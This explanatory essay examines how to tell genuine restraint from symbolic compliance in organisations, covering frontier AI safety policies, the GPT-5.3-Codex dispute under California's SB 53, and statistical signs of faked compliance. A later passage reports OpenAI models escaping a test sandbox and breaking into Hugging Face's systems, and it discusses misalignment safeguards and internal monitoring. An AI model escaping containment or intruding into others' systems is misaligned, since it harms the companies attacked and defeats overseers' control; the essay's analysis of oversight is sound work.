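# Telling genuine restraint from symbolic compliance in organisations that build advanced technology

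## What counts as restraint, and what counts as symbolic compliance

Organisations that build powerful technology sometimes publicly promise to hold back. An AI developer may promise not to release a model until its safeguards pass a test, and a manufacturer may promise to pollute less than the law allows. Regulators, investors and journalists then have to decide how far to trust the promise, usually with less information than the organisation has. The problem is older than AI, and financial auditors, factory inspectors and the people who verify arms-control treaties all work on versions of it.

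A *pledge* is a public statement that an organisation will exercise restraint, whether or not the statement is legally binding. *Restraint* means forgoing something the organisation could do and would expect to gain from. Much inaction is not restraint, because the organisation either could not have acted or would not have expected to gain from acting.

A hypothetical developer promises not to use a new model internally or release it until named safeguards pass. A year later, it has done neither. From outside, any of three other explanations would look just like restraint. The developer may have been unable to serve the model to customers because it lacked the computing power. It may have had no interest in a release because no customer would pay enough to cover the running costs. Or it may have obeyed a government that forbade the release.

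A developer that obeys a poorly enforced ban when it could have profited by evading it has given something up. So has one that freely signs a contract binding itself to its pledge. But when an order leaves a developer no real choice, its inaction is not evidence of what it would have chosen.

*Symbolic compliance* is adopting the visible forms of a commitment, such as a published policy, a committee or an officer with "safety" in the job title, without the conduct or the effect it promises. Research on organisations explains why honest ones can also stop at the forms, which makes symbolic compliance harder to judge.

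### Why organisations adopt forms without substance

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that an organisation's departments, rules and procedures bring it legitimacy as well as coordinating its work, which is the usual explanation for them. They pointed out that researchers kept finding poor coordination: staff broke the rules, and managers left decisions unimplemented. A society has settled beliefs about what a proper organisation contains. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs myths because people take them for granted, whatever their effect on the work. An organisation that adopts the expected structure gains support, resources and a better chance of survival, even if the structure does nothing for the work.

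Formal structures cause problems in practice because general rules fit particular cases badly and different parts of society expect incompatible things. Organisations cope by *decoupling* the structure from the work. They keep the formal structure visible, let daily activity depart from it, and avoid inspections that would compare the two. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's examples, treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. A large defence contractor may be paid for following agreed procedures even if the product is ineffective.

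Meyer and Rowan's argument also implies that we should expect symbolic compliance where an organisation's output is hard to appraise. Customers and governments can show that a car is defective more easily than they can show that a high-school graduate was poorly educated. Meyer and Rowan group research and development units with schools for this reason. The safety of a new AI model also seems hard to appraise, since a customer soon learns whether the model writes working code but not whether its safeguards would stop someone determined to misuse it.

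An organisation can be decoupled without anyone lying. People in it work on the assumption that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and Meyer and Rowan called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". Their paper, a theoretical essay illustrated with cases, makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't estimate how common it is.

Vague laws make symbolic compliance more likely. The sociologist Lauren Edelman made this argument about American civil rights law in a 1992 article, which Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises. The Civil Rights Act outlawed discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define "discrimination", so employers had to decide what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance. In the abstract of a later research grant, Edelman wrote that organisations respond to such laws by creating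 internal legal structures that serve as "symbols of attention to law". She left open how far those structures shape an organisation's internal legal culture. A voluntary pledge is worse in one respect, because the developer that must interpret a phrase such as "adequate safeguards" also chose it.

Sometimes the law directly rewards symbolic compliance. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, written by the law professor Krawiec in 2003 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, examines the many areas of United States law that reduce or remove a firm's liability if it can show "effective" internal compliance structures, such as conduct codes and compliance programmes. Krawiec argued that the outward signs of an effective system are "easily mimicked", while courts and regulators struggle to determine real effectiveness, particularly after the event. A firm that profits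 from prohibited conduct can therefore install a programme, gain the legal protection and continue the conduct. It might do so because penalties are low, detection is poor, or its managers benefit from the misconduct while others bear most of the losses. Krawiec found little evidence that such structures reduced misconduct and growing evidence that they did not, though she thought most corporate managers were genuinely committed to preventing violations.

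### The two gaps

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) reviewed the research on decoupling. Most of it concerned the *policy–practice gap*, in which a rule exists on paper but people do not follow it. They thought the *means–ends gap*, in which people follow the rule but it does not achieve its stated purpose, was more common and more consequential.

The hypothetical developer could have either gap. It would have a policy–practice gap if its policy barred internal use of the new model until the safeguards passed a test, but engineers were already using the model to write code. It would have a means–ends gap if everyone obeyed the policy and the safeguards passed, but the test consisted of blunt requests for dangerous information, phrased as no serious misuser would phrase them. An auditor comparing conduct with policy could find the first gap in the access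 logs but would miss the second, because everyone would be following the policy.

A means–ends gap can look like diligence. Bromley and Powell argued that when the link between means and ends is unclear, attempts to monitor and evaluate work make internal structures more complex, keep the organisation in perpetual reform and often divert resources from its core goals. A safety policy that has been revised five times, with a new committee each time, might reflect real learning or just perpetual reform. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on researchers who study corporate social responsibility to move on from whether companies implement their programmes and examine how the programmes affect the environment and society.

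Closing the gap between an organisation's rules and its practice may widen the gap between its practice and the rules' purpose. A precise rule, such as a fixed list of tests with a pass mark, makes departures easy to spot. But Meyer and Rowan expected general rules like this to fit particular cases badly, and a new model may be dangerous in some way the list omits.

Finding a gap between policy and practice does not establish why it exists. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside the firms. In firms under identical pressures, practice departed from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without coordinating with each other, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned.

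A similar pattern appears in technology companies. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics in industry. Many had managed to establish release processes, documentation and reusable tools, but these practices were significantly decoupled from any change in the direction of products. The staff lacked authority over the product, depended on support from leadership, found speculative harms hard to communicate and clashed with product teams over features and deployment timelines. They could win arguments by invoking regulation or product quality, but had less success with concerns that fitted neither. The interviews describe sincere people doing real work that barely changed their organisations' products, though this is the ethics staff's own account of their influence, and product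 managers might describe it differently.

Anyone judging an organisation's restraint should ask who has the power to stop a release. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, distinguishes visibly setting up committees, policies and roles from being able to exercise authority over an AI system's behaviour and deployment. One of his examples of the first without the second is an advisory committee with no veto. He offers no data for his larger hypothesis, that more regulation may leave organisations with less control, but the distinction is useful even without that hypothesis.

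### Holding back to keep a law away

An organisation may also keep a pledge in full, and give something up to do so, for a reason that has little to do with the harm the pledge is meant to prevent. For example, it may keep the pledge because voluntary restraint can persuade people that legislation is unnecessary.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on whether voluntary action by companies reduces support for regulation among voters, activists and government officials. Participants first said how strongly they supported strict environmental rules, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They were then told about voluntary commitments that varied in depth (for example, packaging with 70% or 30% recycled content) and breadth (every company in the industry or only half), and were asked about the strict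 rules again. Relatively modest programmes reduced support for regulation in all three groups, most strongly when the whole industry took part.

In a summary for general readers, Malhotra (2019) reported results from the team's simulations. With no self-regulation, the side favouring regulation dominated in 68% of cases. Broad and deep commitments cut that to 4%, and broad but shallow ones cut it to 16%, so the weaker promise achieved about four fifths of the effect. Deep commitments by only part of an industry made little difference. These numbers come from simulations and from what people said about environmental policy, and a real announcement could have the opposite effect by alerting the public to a problem. Still, they show why an industry might prefer a modest pledge that everyone signs to a demanding one that only some will accept.

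Whether a firm has this motive depends on the setting. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a formal model of a firm facing activists. In the model, when a public regulator is present, the firm regulates itself to pre-empt public rules. Without a regulator, the possibility of self-regulation hurts the firm, because activists will keep up a costly boycott to obtain it. The same promise can therefore be an attempt to pre-empt a law in one industry and a concession to activists in another.

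A company that restrains itself to forestall regulation may still make a real sacrifice. The vaping company JUUL restricted in-store sales of the sweet and fruity flavours that appeal to children and teenagers. Malhotra interprets this as an attempt to prevent a ban on all in-store sales, or on all flavours including mint and menthol. If he is right, JUUL gave up some sales to protect others. The restriction would not be a sham, but it couldn't be relied on to outlast the threat of a ban.

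### Three questions a check may answer

A pledge like JUUL's is hard to classify as simply genuine or fake because that verdict runs together three questions:

- Did the organisation keep the pledge?
- Did keeping it hold anything back?
- Would the organisation still keep it if breaking it became more profitable?

Test results, access logs and release dates can largely establish whether the hypothetical developer kept its pledge. Judging whether the pledge restrained the developer requires comparing what it did with what it would have done otherwise. If it had always planned to launch in June, and the safeguards passed in May, it kept the pledge and gave up nothing. The same is true if the safeguard test is one that every model passes.

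Only the question about higher profits concerns intention. While a pledge is easy to keep, a developer that means it behaves the same as one that merely finds it convenient. Their behaviour differs once the pledge becomes harder to keep, for example because a rival launches first or investors grow impatient. An organisation has no single mind, so "intention" here means how the people in charge are disposed to decide under that sort of pressure, and those people can change. Anyone judging intention must also specify how much higher the profits would be, because few commitments would survive every possible temptation, and no organisation would count as sincere if that were the standard.

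*Auditability* is the degree to which an outsider can trace and test what the organisation did, using records and systems it cannot easily alter. It is most useful for establishing whether the organisation kept the pledge. It can also help establish whether the organisation held anything back, provided the records include launch plans and sales forecasts that predate the decision to wait. Accurate records are not enough if important ones are missing, so the records also need *completeness*, meaning that those shown to a checker include everything relevant.

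*Reversibility* is how quickly, cheaply and quietly someone can undo a decision, and it has to be judged separately for each decision. A developer can withdraw a pledge by editing a web page, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The easier a pledge is to undo, the less its survival today helps predict whether it will hold next year. If a pledge is very hard to undo, the developer may keep it even after its leaders have changed their minds, in which case its conduct shows how binding the pledge is rather than what the leaders now want. Their willingness to bind themselves is better evidence of their intentions. It may be a *costly signal*, an action that informs observers about an organisation's intentions because one with other intentions would lose too much by copying it.

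An *external check* is any test of the organisation's claims by people it does not control, including auditors, regulators, journalists and courts. It reduces how much anyone judging the organisation must take on trust, but it can also change the conduct it is supposed to measure. A developer that expects an inspection may keep its pledge for fear of exposure, which benefits the public but is poor evidence of what the developer would do unwatched. Meyer and Rowan argue that inspection also lowers morale, because it violates the assumption that everyone is acting competently and in good faith, and that organisations respond by turning it into another ceremony. An outsider's visit is therefore not enough to show that the organisation's claims were tested.

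### The two errors

An assessor can wrongly clear a pretender or condemn a sincere organisation. Krawiec's argument helps explain why visible compliance structures do so little to prevent either mistake. Pretenders adopt them for legal protection, but sincere firms need them too, because even a well-run company will have some violations and the law treats firms without the expected structures harshly.

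Suppose 95 of every 100 sincere developers have a safety committee, and so do 90 of every 100 pretenders. Someone who is 50% confident that a developer is sincere should become only about 51% confident after learning that it has a committee. Learning that it has none should lower their confidence to 33%, but few developers of either kind lack one.

People who wrongly condemn a sincere organisation have usually found a real fault. They see a gap between policy and practice and infer bad faith, when the cause may be poor coordination, as in some of the firms that Crilly and colleagues studied, or safety staff who lack the authority to change a product. Openness makes this error more likely, because anyone who only counts known failures will prefer a developer that ran no tests to one that published its failed tests.

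If the evidence stays the same, a stricter standard clears fewer pretenders but condemns more sincere organisations. Only better evidence reduces both errors. Until it is available, where to set the standard depends largely on whether the release can be reversed. If the judge wrongly clears a pretender that then releases its model for anyone to download, the model can't be recalled when the mistake is found. Wrongly condemning a sincere developer may cause only a delay, but the harm grows if it happens often, because developers will learn that real restraint earns them no more trust than symbolic compliance.

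## Turning a promise into claims that can be checked

A pledge can be checked only if some possible event would count as breaking it. Suppose a developer announces, "We will not deploy our new model until we are confident that appropriate safeguards are in place." If its engineers use the model to write code, the developer can say that internal use is not deployment. If outsiders get past the safeguards on the day of release, it can say that it was confident before the release.

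The table sets that announcement beside a version that could turn out to be false. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Part of the pledge | Vague wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Act forgone | "deploy our new model" | Nobody inside or outside the company uses the model or any version derived from it. Up to 40 named safety testers are exempt. |
| Trigger | "appropriate safeguards are in place" | The ban starts when training ends. It lifts when outside testers, after 300 hours of trying, have got the model to fulfil fewer than 5 of 100 harmful requests that the developer has not seen. |
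| Who decides | "we are confident" | The head of the outside team signs a pass or a fail. The chief executive can delay a release after a pass but cannot permit one after a fail. |
| Period | None given | The pledge covers every model whose training ends before 31 December 2028. |
| Amendment | None given | The developer publishes any change or new interpretation 60 days before it takes effect. No change applies to a model already in training. |
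| Evidence | None given | The developer keeps access logs and the results of every test, including abandoned ones, for five years, and sends an outside custodian a copy each day. |
| Conduct without the pledge | None given | Before announcing the pledge, the developer gives the custodian its current launch plan and sales forecast. |

With the checkable wording, one log entry can be enough to prove a breach. If an engineer outside the testing team ran the model on 3 March and the testers signed the pass on 10 April, the developer broke its pledge, however safe it believed the model to be. Testers have to be exempt, because they can't test a model without running it, but the exemption needs a list of names. Otherwise the developer could call any internal use a test.

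The trigger is the event that starts or lifts the restriction, and the people who decide whether it has happened may have a lot to lose. Holden Karnofsky helped design the safety policy of the AI developer Anthropic, which would have required a slowdown if the company's systems had certain capabilities. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that he later described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the systems lacked those capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but an outsider who had only the company's verdict couldn't tell whether he was right.

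An amendment rule should cover new interpretations as well as new text, since either can change what the pledge forbids. The rule can also allow exceptions without making the pledge meaningless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm, lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. An outsider could easily check the public acknowledgement but could hardly check the judgement about overall risk.

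The launch plan and sales forecast are used to judge whether the pledge restrained the developer at all. A developer could exaggerate its restraint by writing a plan with an unrealistically early launch date, so the custodian should ask for documents the company was already using for other purposes, such as a board-approved budget or a contract for computing power.

A fixed test can miss a new danger, and Microsoft defends the qualitative capability thresholds in its policy because they offer flexibility while the science of risk assessment is still developing. The checkable pledge makes the test a minimum, so the chief executive may still hold back a model that passed if something else about it looks dangerous, but may not release one that failed.

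### Scoring vague pledges after the fact

When an organisation leaves these parts out, outsiders sometimes try to supply them later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight commitments that the White House secured from leading AI companies in 2023. The commitments covered matters such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on safety, but they included no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough.

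Their scope also changed. The commitments that the first seven companies signed in July 2023 applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals might never have built a model they covered. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force, but people could disagree about which law would count.

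Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. They then scored 16 companies, including Apple, which had signed in 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the search found enough evidence in the company's own published documents to show it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting documents at the end of 2024. Using the original words kept the rubric faithful to the commitments but also carried over some of their vagueness. One indicator is whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and the scorers had to develop more specific criteria as they disagreed.

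The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can use them to run the model. Companies averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The commitment had three indicators, so the companies together earned about 8 of a possible 48 points.

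The 11 companies that scored zero may still protect their weights, because a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same score as a company with no security. Some have a good reason not to publish, since describing their defences against insiders might help an insider. Others may have published something that the search missed, as companies often take down documents or place them several layers deep in their websites. A score of 1 is also uncertain because it relies on what the company says about itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that companies could be keeping their commitments without publishing any evidence, and that companies control their scores by choosing what to publish.

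A zero is stronger evidence of a broken commitment when companies that keep the commitment rarely stay quiet about it. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 60 protect their weights properly, but 42 of those 60 publish nothing about it. The 40 that don't protect their weights publish nothing either. So 42 of the 82 silent companies are keeping the commitment, and silence is almost useless as evidence. A commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws is different, because a secret reward scheme attracts no reports. If 60 of the 100 companies ran a scheme, perhaps only 3 of them would fail to advertise it, so just 3 of the 43 silent companies would be keeping the commitment.

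A company's silence is itself a breach only if the company promised to publish. Of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting included such a promise. This is a strong reason for a pledge to specify from the start what evidence the company will publish. Wang and colleagues recommended that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report listing what they did to meet it, partly so that readers could see whether it had changed the companies' conduct. A company that promised such a report and failed to produce it could no longer claim to be complying quietly.

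### What frontier safety policies specify

Since 2023 several developers have published longer and more specific pledges about what they will do as their most capable models become dangerous. These pledges are usually called frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed in December 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies, so it is not a detached observer. The table matches the elements METR counted to the parts of a checkable pledge.

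| Part of the pledge | Nearest element in the comparison | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Act forgone | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Act forgone | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Trigger | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Trigger | Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
| Trigger | Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Who decides | Accountability | 12 |
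| Amendment | Process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Period | None | – |
| Evidence | None | – |
| Conduct without the pledge | None | – |

Every policy allows for revision, and a quarter of them set no condition for halting deployment. Cohere's sets no condition for halting development either, so by this count the policy doesn't require the company to give anything up. The count was made before February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

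The blanks in the lower rows mark parts that METR did not count, though individual policies may still cover them. OpenAI, for example, promises to document the reports that go to its internal safety group and the group's reasoning. The high figure for accountability overstates how clearly the policies establish who decides. METR counted intentions to set up internal or external oversight, and a company can intend to have oversight without naming anyone who could stop a release.

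A tally of elements also doesn't measure how well a company drafted them. Gallagher, drawing on tracking by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes two triggers that failed in practice. One was Google's promise to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an updated reasoning mode, Deep Think, that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, where its Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. Gallagher thinks Deep Think was running on a new model, which Google announced a week later. Because "material" was not defined, Google could argue that even a gain of 53 percentage points did not require a new evaluation.

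xAI did use a number. In August 2025 it undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The trigger was exact, but the company still had room to argue about which models it covered. In the example pledge, the words "every model" and "any version derived from it" close off that argument.

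### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

METR found all nine of the elements it looked for in only six frameworks, including OpenAI's. One row of OpenAI's framework still led to a public dispute about whether the company had broken its word. The dispute had legal weight because SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and prohibits them from making misleading statements about their compliance.

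In the framework, a model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The framework lists two risks for this level, alongside safeguards. The first is that attackers might use the model to automate and multiply their attacks. The second is that a model that also has a "Long-range Autonomy capability" could get around OpenAI's own controls and leave the company unable to track other risks. Long-range autonomy means being able to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without a human directing them.

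The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment". That entry does not mention autonomy.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the testing and safeguards of its new coding model, the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. In a note near the end, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every such model needed the internal safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

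The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework, and so of possibly breaking SB 53. The group argued that the High classification was enough to require the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

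The text gives OpenAI's reading some support. Only one danger in the row involves a misaligned model, and that danger depends on autonomy. The framework also tells staff to choose safeguards by working out how a harm could plausibly happen. If the danger cannot arise without autonomy, a model that has none doesn't need a safeguard against it.

The critics' reading fits the safeguards column better, since OpenAI wrote a condition about internal deployment into that entry and could have written one about autonomy. The framework also lists a model's "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI might make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. So a lack of autonomy looks more like something for OpenAI to demonstrate when it assesses the safeguards than a reason to skip the assessment. In a separate table, the entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment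 safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked category. But that sentence can mean either any High model or only a High model that is also autonomous, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

OpenAI disclosed that its internal monitoring system covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools but reviewed activity only after the fact. OpenAI wrote that the system therefore did not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report on internal deployment would require. So if the critics' reading of the wording is right, OpenAI came close to conceding the breach in its own document.

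Even on OpenAI's reading, someone still had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitute measures. It told Fortune that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The other evidence in the card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage cyber operations, but a US government team saw it producing new results after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI thought the model's performance in simulated networks suggested better long-horizon autonomy. OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two capabilities differently, treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that capability out, but withholding the internal safeguards because it had no evidence of autonomy.

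None of this proves bad faith, because OpenAI wrote the disputed row ten months before the release and its wording could as easily be careless as calculated. The timing of the clarification is harder to defend. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could have amended the row before the launch, but instead it published its interpretation in the same document that announced the model. Under a rule like the one in the example pledge, that interpretation would have come too late to apply to GPT-5.3-Codex.

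### What happened afterwards

In February the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 there was still no public finding about which reading was right.

By then, a more serious event had drawn the state's attention. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation into the incident and broader monitoring of whether AI companies obey state law. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,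 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The attack showed that models acting on their own inside a developer's network were a real danger. It did not settle what the framework had meant in February, because it involved later models that were being tested. It also exposed a gap in the wording of SB 53, which obliges developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that the duty did not cover this one. The duty applies only when an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

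In August OpenAI had to apply another row of the framework, which requires it to "halt further development" of a model with the higher, "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller-scale training went on. OpenAI says the new security work was costly and delayed its research. Whether it was obliged to do more depends partly on whether smaller training runs count as "further development", which the wording leaves unclear.

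OpenAI promised in February to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, and in August it said again that the framework would change. In September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical but still linked to the April 2025 version. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company tests and monitors models that its staff use, but no revised framework appears to have accompanied it. The disputed row therefore still seems to be in force for the next model that OpenAI rates as High.

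## How compliance is faked, and the traces each method leaves

A checker can learn from a clearly worded pledge what would count as a breach, but not where to look for one. Organisations rarely need to forge records to fake compliance, although the payments company Wirecard did so to hide missing cash. Most of the known methods leave accurate records that look wrong only when compared with something else, such as the original promise, the results of similar organisations or the same product in ordinary use.

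### Announcing without acting

The simplest method is to announce a policy, take the credit and then do little. Share buybacks are a good place to study this because researchers can compare the number of shares a company announced it would buy with the number it bought. In a buyback programme, the board authorises the company to buy a stated number of its own shares. Buying them returns cash to shareholders that managers might otherwise spend on expansion or perks, and the share price usually rises when the programme is announced. But the company doesn't say when it will buy, and it may end up buying few shares or none.

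Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 544 share buyback programmes that large American corporations adopted between September 1986 and December 1990. In the five years after adoption, companies bought an average of 9% of the authorised shares each year, or less than half in total. Under their earlier programmes, they had left an average of 57% of the shares unbought.

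Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board, for instance because he or she also chaired it or was already in the job when most of the directors joined. They also bought back less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had neglected buyback programmes. Companies that had failed to carry out a promised long-term incentive plan for executives were more likely to neglect their buybacks too. But the effect of the chief executive's power was small. When the chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average, annual purchases were about 0.4 percentage points lower, too small a difference to help a checker much in judging any one company.

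A company may have honest reasons for not buying back shares. Westphal and Zajac mention an unexpected research project, a price war and a lawsuit. They argued that such events happen more or less at random and so could not explain the link between not buying and having a powerful chief executive. That argument is sound across hundreds of companies, but a lawsuit may still be the whole explanation for one of them. Dates can help test this. If a company blames a lawsuit but had bought nothing in the two years before anyone sued, the lawsuit explains little of its failure to buy.

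A company can benefit from announcing a measure even if it never carries it out. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied over 400 corporations across ten years and found that symbolic actions could raise share prices and deter more substantive reforms. In the buyback study, companies with more institutional investors carried out less of what they had announced, so sophisticated shareholders were no protection.

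A checker could apply the same test to an AI developer that promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research. The checker would divide the computing power that safety staff used each quarter by the amount promised.

Many announcements contain no number to divide by, so a checker can instead compare how much an organisation says about an activity with a separate sign of that activity. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, did this for companies listed in mainland China, using 34,924 annual observations from 2015 to 2024. They counted the AI-related words in each annual report and the AI patents each company obtained. They then used a regression to predict how much a company with those patents, in that industry and of that size, would normally say about AI. They treated talk above the predicted level as a sign of "AI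 washing", meaning talk that exceeds real AI activity.

Companies with more unexplained talk were more likely to receive government innovation subsidies the following year, and more likely to have regulatory violations. Unexplained talk did not predict an official inquiry one year ahead but did predict one two years ahead. The effect was small, with each extra unit on the study's scale raising the chance by only 0.6 percentage points. A clean regulatory record a year after an announcement is therefore weak evidence that the announcement was honest. Lenders also took time to react, charging these companies lower interest rates than others until a national plan made AI a priority in 2021. The companies' borrowing costs then rose by about an eighth of a percentage point relative to those of other companies.

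The label "AI washing" is less certain than the numbers. A regression's errors average zero, so some companies will always appear to talk too much about AI, even if all of them are honest. A retailer that buys its AI tools from a supplier may also have plenty to report and nothing to patent. The borrowing result held when Xu and colleagues left out software and telecoms companies, which often protect their AI through secrecy, and when they counted patent applications instead of granted patents. These checks don't account for companies that buy their AI from suppliers.

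### Managing results to a threshold

When a rule has a pass mark, an organisation that would narrowly miss it has a strong reason to alter the result slightly. A single narrow pass does not prove that this happened, but an unusual number of them can reveal the practice. In company accounts, the mark is zero, which separates a loss from a profit. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits in reported earnings. Pollution readings in the Indian state of Gujarat similarly clustered just below the legal limit.

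Nobody can see a gap or a bulge without some idea of what honest results would look like. The usual assumption is that the counts would change smoothly, so that neighbouring bands show roughly how many results to expect in each one. Suppose many developers adopt the safeguard test in the example pledge, which a model passes if it fulfils fewer than 5 of 100 harmful requests. Their published scores, in this invented case, look like this:

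| Harmful requests fulfilled, of 100 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 21 | 22 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 23 |

Going by the neighbouring scores, about 22 models should have scored 4 and about 22 should have scored 5. The actual counts are 19 too high at 4 and 19 too low at 5, so about 19 developers probably turned a narrow fail into a narrow pass. We can't tell from the counts which 19 did so, and a model picked at random from the 41 that scored 4 is slightly more likely to be one of the 22 expected there. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, make the same point about company accounts, where the pattern is evidence that some firms did this but does not identify them.

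The surplus at 4 matters as much as the shortage at 5, because together they suggest that results moved from 5 to 4. If developers had only withheld their failures, there would be too few models at 5, 6 and 7 and no surplus at 4.

A surplus can have a good cause. A developer whose model scores 6 might strengthen its safeguards until the model scores 4, which is what the test was meant to encourage. Another developer might change nothing and repeat the test with new questions. If its model fulfils 6% of harmful requests in the long run, it has a 28% chance of scoring 4 or lower on any one set of 100, and an 80% chance of doing so at least once in five sets. Both developers would publish a 4, and only a complete log of tests would distinguish them, by showing how many attempts came before the pass and what the developer changed between them.

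Financial accounts raise the same difficulty. Managers can turn a small loss into a small profit by adjusting an estimate or by changing the business itself, for example by delaying maintenance. Burgstahler and Chuk count both as earnings management.

The pattern can also come from the way researchers handle the data. Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 and 2009 that the small losses were missing largely because of dividing earnings by share price, leaving some companies out of the sample, and differences between profitable and loss-making companies. The gap disappeared when they changed the method.

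Burgstahler and Chuk replied that the new method had hidden a real gap. A company worth $1 billion can shift its earnings by far more than one worth $10 million, so the same band width cannot suit both. With bands scaled to company size, the gap reappeared among the larger three quarters of companies, while the evidence for the smallest quarter was inconclusive. Burgstahler was defending his own earlier finding, but he and Chuk could also point to work by Gilliam and colleagues, who had found that the gap disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on corporate reporting. That should not have happened if the gap were an artefact of the method.

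A checker should set the width of the bands before looking at the results, based on how far an organisation could plausibly move a result. Bands that are much too wide hide the few altered results among many honest ones, while much narrower bands than needed spread the altered results out until no single band looks odd.

### Behaving well only under test

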